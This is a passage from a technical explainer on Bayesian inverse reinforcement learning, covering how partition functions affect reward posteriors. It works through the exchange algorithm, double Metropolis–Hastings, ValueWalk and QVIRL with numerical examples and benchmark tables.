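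Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach's *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* uses a policy's samples without estimating Z. Each reward corresponds to a goal state that the demonstrator wants to reach. The method trains a policy to reach many goals, generates trajectories with it, and trains a network to predict the goal from the trajectory. The simulated trajectories already occur with the right frequencies for each goal, so the network accounts for Z implicitly. People pass through easily reached states on the way to other places, and a method that ignores Z can mistake such a state for the goal. The paper proves that an existing method without Z sometimes imitates the wrong policy. In the experiments, the new method also outperformed that method when both used the goal the new method had inferred, so better policy training explains part of its lead.

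The network's guesses are only as good as the policy that generated its examples. If the policy takes detours to a goal that people reach directly, the network learns to associate that goal with detours, so a person who walks straight there seems to want something else.

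## How does a Bayesian method cope when the sum changes with every candidate reward?

Guided cost learning and similar methods return a single reward. But a few demonstrations usually fit many rewards, so a Bayesian learner estimates the whole posterior over rewards. A robot can use the posterior to avoid actions that would be terrible under some plausible reward, or to decide when to ask for another demonstration. The drive-to-work example had only two hypotheses, so computing the posterior took two partition functions. If the reward weights can take any value, the learner has to evaluate the likelihood at thousands of candidates, each with its own partition function Z.

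### The ratio that doesn't cancel

The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the candidate rewards that visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the learner stands at weights θ, proposes nearby weights θ′, and moves there with probability min(1, a). For one demonstration d, β = 1 and proposals that are equally likely in both directions,

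a = [exp(r′(d)) P(θ′)] / [exp(r(d)) P(θ)] × Z(θ) / Z(θ′)

where r and r′ are the returns under θ and θ′. The evidence, P(d), is the same for θ and θ′, so it cancels, which is why MCMC is so useful for posteriors. The ratio of partition functions does not cancel, and with K independent demonstrations it enters to the power K.

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2006), call such a posterior doubly intractable, a term Lyne et al. (2013) credit to them. MCMC is exact only after infinitely many steps, and here every step requires a sum that is infeasible to compute. Murray and colleagues prefer "partition function" to "normalizing constant" because the quantity varies with the parameters.

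In the drive to work, the flat road d has a return of −4 under both hypotheses. A chain that jumps between the hypotheses and leaves out Z therefore accepts every move and spends half its time at each. With Z included, a is 3.03 for a move from hypothesis 1 to hypothesis 2 and 0.33 for the move back. The chain spends 75 percent of its time at "dislikes hills", which matches the direct calculation.

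Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show that a learner can ignore Z if it is the same for every candidate reward. For linear rewards with weights of unit length, this holds if the feature totals of all trajectories are spread evenly in every direction around zero. Hoegerman and Losey say the totals must form a sphere centred at zero, but a filled ball with the same even spread would also work, and a sphere with most trajectories crowded on one side would not. Trajectories in real tasks are rarely spread this evenly.

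In one example, a person shows a robot the angle at which to hold a cup. Holding it exactly horizontal has a reward of −5 for someone who wants it horizontal and −1.57 for someone who wants it vertical, because the two candidate rewards have different scales. If the person demonstrates the horizontal angle, then at β = 1 and with equal priors, the posterior probability that they want the cup horizontal is 0.95 when the likelihood includes the partition function Z and 0.03 when it doesn't.

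### The exchange algorithm

Murray and colleagues avoid computing Z by drawing an imaginary demonstration at every step:

1. Propose new weights θ′.
2. Draw an imaginary demonstration w from the Boltzmann model with weights θ′.
3. Compute a, with exp(r(w)) / exp(r′(w)) in place of Z(θ) / Z(θ′).
4. Move to θ′ with probability min(1, a).

The substitute is an unbiased importance-sampling estimate of Z(θ) / Z(θ′) from a single draw. Murray and colleagues prove that the chain still settles on the correct distribution, although a noisy estimate in the acceptance rule normally makes it settle on the wrong one. In their proof, θ accounts for the real demonstration and θ′ for the imaginary one before the move, and the move swaps them. The probabilities of both arrangements have the same two partition functions in the denominator, so these cancel in the ratio.

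Suppose the chain in the driving example is at hypothesis 2 and proposes hypothesis 1. An imaginary driver who cares only about distance takes the hill road 71 percent of the time. When that happens, the substitute ratio is exp(−6) / exp(−3), or 0.05, and the chain usually stays at hypothesis 2. When the imaginary driver takes a flat road, the ratio is 1 and the chain moves. The overall probability of moving is 0.33, exactly as before, and the learner never computed Z.

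Step 2 is difficult because it requires an exact draw from the model. On a road network, the backward pass makes such draws possible, but it also gives Z, so the exchange algorithm isn't needed there. For a robot arm, neither exact draws nor Z is available.

Hoegerman and Losey therefore use an approximate version, double Metropolis–Hastings, which produces the imaginary trajectory with a second random walk. This second walk starts from one of the demonstrations and changes it a little at a time under the proposed reward. The result is exact only if the second walk runs long enough.

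Their algorithm also uses one imaginary trajectory for all K demonstrations, whereas the swap argument requires one for each. After three drives along d, for example, the correct posterior on "dislikes hills" is 0.97, but a chain that reuses a single exact draw gives 0.77, and further drives don't raise it.

Even so, the method did well in experiments. In each of three simulated robot tasks, 100 simulated people gave three demonstrations each. Double Metropolis–Hastings had the smallest errors in every task and leaving Z out had the largest, at both β = 5 and β = 25. Double Metropolis–Hastings also beat replacing Z with an average over random trajectories or with the exponential of the best return. Ten volunteers then corrected a real arm by hand, and the method again had the lowest error and regret when it accounted for each correction building on the last. These experiments measured the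 distance from the posterior's mean to the true weights. They are good evidence for the point estimate, but they don't test whether the posterior has the right width, which is where a reused trajectory would do the most harm.

### What the 2007 equations leave out

The action-level model of Ramachandran and Amir has much shorter sums. They write the probability of one recorded action as exp(β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ has to be the sum over the actions available in state sᵢ. Those Q-values depend on the reward, so Zᵢ does too. But the posterior for a whole record, with R for the reward function, appears in their paper as

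P(R | record) = (1/Z′) exp(β Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) P(R)

They say that Z′ is hard to compute but that sampling needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points. The evidence cancels in that ratio, but the Zᵢ, which the formula has absorbed into the constant, do not.

Suppose a person chooses between two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0 and takes the better one, which has probability 0.73 at β = 1. If the discount factor is 0.9, adding 0.1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 1. The person's choices don't change, but the printed formula multiplies the score by e, or about 2.7. With 20 recorded actions, the factor is about 485 million. Under a uniform prior with an upper limit, the formula would push all rewards towards the limit.

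A method that ignores changes in the sum can also give a higher score to a reward under which the person chose badly. If the chosen and rejected actions had Q-values of 2 and 5, the chosen action would have a probability of only 0.05, yet it would score higher than with Q-values of 1 and 0.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that the normalizer stops a learner from favouring rewards that raise the return of every trajectory. Their own posterior is doubly intractable and takes more computation, because each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem. They observe an engineer writing a reward function for a robot, so the choice set consists of all the reward functions the engineer could have written. They approximate the sum with a random sample of reward functions.

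Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler converges quickly also drops the Zᵢ. Restoring them changes only the constants, because the proof assumes rewards of order 1/N for N states, which makes the Q-values so small that the likelihood is nearly flat. That assumption is the bigger problem. Ramachandran and Amir argue that rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but shrinking the rewards at a fixed β models the person as choosing almost at random. If β rises to compensate, the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with N.

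In a test with 16 states, their sampled rewards resembled the true distribution, so their program may have kept the sums. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) still gives the posterior with a single 1/Z. Other papers, including *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), write out the sum over actions, although Hoegerman and Losey list the 2019 paper among those that may not account for the normalizer.

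### Sampling values instead of rewards

Restoring the sum adds only a few exponentials per recorded state. Most of the computation goes into the Q-values, because each candidate reward requires solving a new planning problem.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this cost by moving in small steps. It walks on a grid of reward vectors and keeps track of the optimal policy for the current one. At each step, it

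1. picks a neighbouring reward vector on the grid,
2. computes the Q-values of the old policy under the new rewards, which takes only linear algebra,
3. checks whether some action now beats the old policy's choice, and if so repairs the policy with a few rounds of policy iteration (a standard planning method),
4. accepts or rejects the new rewards.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the direction. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and computes the rewards that would produce them:

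R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b), with the maximum over the actions b in s′

If an action has a Q-value of 8 and leads to a state whose best Q-value is 10, then with γ = 0.9 its reward must be 8 − 9 = −1, so no planning is needed to find it. The likelihood uses the proposed Q-values directly, and the prior applies to the computed rewards. A correction factor is also needed because equal volumes of Q-values don't correspond to equal volumes of rewards, which is the base-measure problem again. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting the factor made little practical difference.

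ValueWalk replaces the maximum with a smooth version, which makes the calculation differentiable. It can then use the gradient of the posterior to propose distant rewards that it is still likely to accept. To separate the effects of the two improvements, the comparison also includes a version of PolicyWalk that uses gradients. The table shows the seconds each method needed to produce one effective sample, a measure that accounts for the similarity between successive steps of a chain.

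| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times faster than the original method. Using gradients accounts for a factor of 13, and working with Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. On the smallest grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors, as they should if both are correct.

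ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks with continuous states, including landing a spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours on a graphics processor. AVRIL, from Chan and van der Schaar's *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), took one to five minutes. AVRIL fits a simple distribution to the posterior over rewards instead of sampling from it, but it keeps only one estimate of the Q-values. ValueWalk reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations.

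### Fitting a distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called QVIRL, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it. A neural network gives the mean and spread of each Q-value and the correlation between any two. The correlations matter because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves the choice probabilities there unchanged, so the demonstrations determine the differences between Q-values much better than the Q-values themselves.

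Modeling the Q-values as Gaussian requires two approximations. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL combines the actions two at a time and treats each intermediate maximum as Gaussian. The average of a softmax over uncertain Q-values has no exact formula, so QVIRL uses an approximate one. The sum over actions remains, but it now contains the means and spreads of the Q-values.

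To measure accuracy, the researchers ran ValueWalk for 5,000 samples on each of 100 random grids of 64 squares and used the result as a reference. The learner received five demonstrations of five steps each. In the last row, 0 is the return of random behaviour and 100 is the return of the best policy.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
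| True action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted action probabilities | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Return when planning for the average reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as wide as they should be, whereas AVRIL is badly overconfident. But the third row shows that QVIRL's predictions of single actions are only slightly closer to the reference than AVRIL's. The simulated demonstrators chose by the formula that the learner assumed, with the same β, so the comparison tests how good the approximation is, not how well the formula describes people.

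QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from screen images, with 20 demonstrations of each. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the Q-values and gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740.

### Continuous actions and whole trajectories

All of QVIRL's experiments use a small set of discrete actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that with continuous actions the sum becomes an integral relative to a reference measure. This makes the action-level posterior doubly intractable again. ValueWalk can replace the integral with uniformly sampled actions, which works in a few dimensions but not for the torques of a seven-joint arm. The learner also needs the best action in each state to turn Q-values into rewards.

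For trajectory-level models on a network, a learner can compute Z exactly from the soft values, as in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). But an MCMC sampler would have to solve for those values again at every candidate reward.

ValueWalk's reversal should also work here. The learner would propose soft values and subtract to get the rewards. If every trip ends at a destination, any finite proposal would give rewards with a finite Z. But this requires as many free rewards as there are values. The taxi study of Ziebart and colleagues had 22 weights for 900,000 turns, so almost no proposed set of values would match any setting of the weights.

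For a robot arm, that leaves approximate draws like Hoegerman and Losey's, which can miss distant alternatives. In the pillar example, where there may be a puddle on the left, an inner walk that starts from a demonstration on the right and takes small steps will rarely cross to the left. If the walk stays on the right, the imaginary trajectory has the same return whether or not the person minds puddles, so the acceptance ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 0.50 no matter how often the person avoids the puddle.
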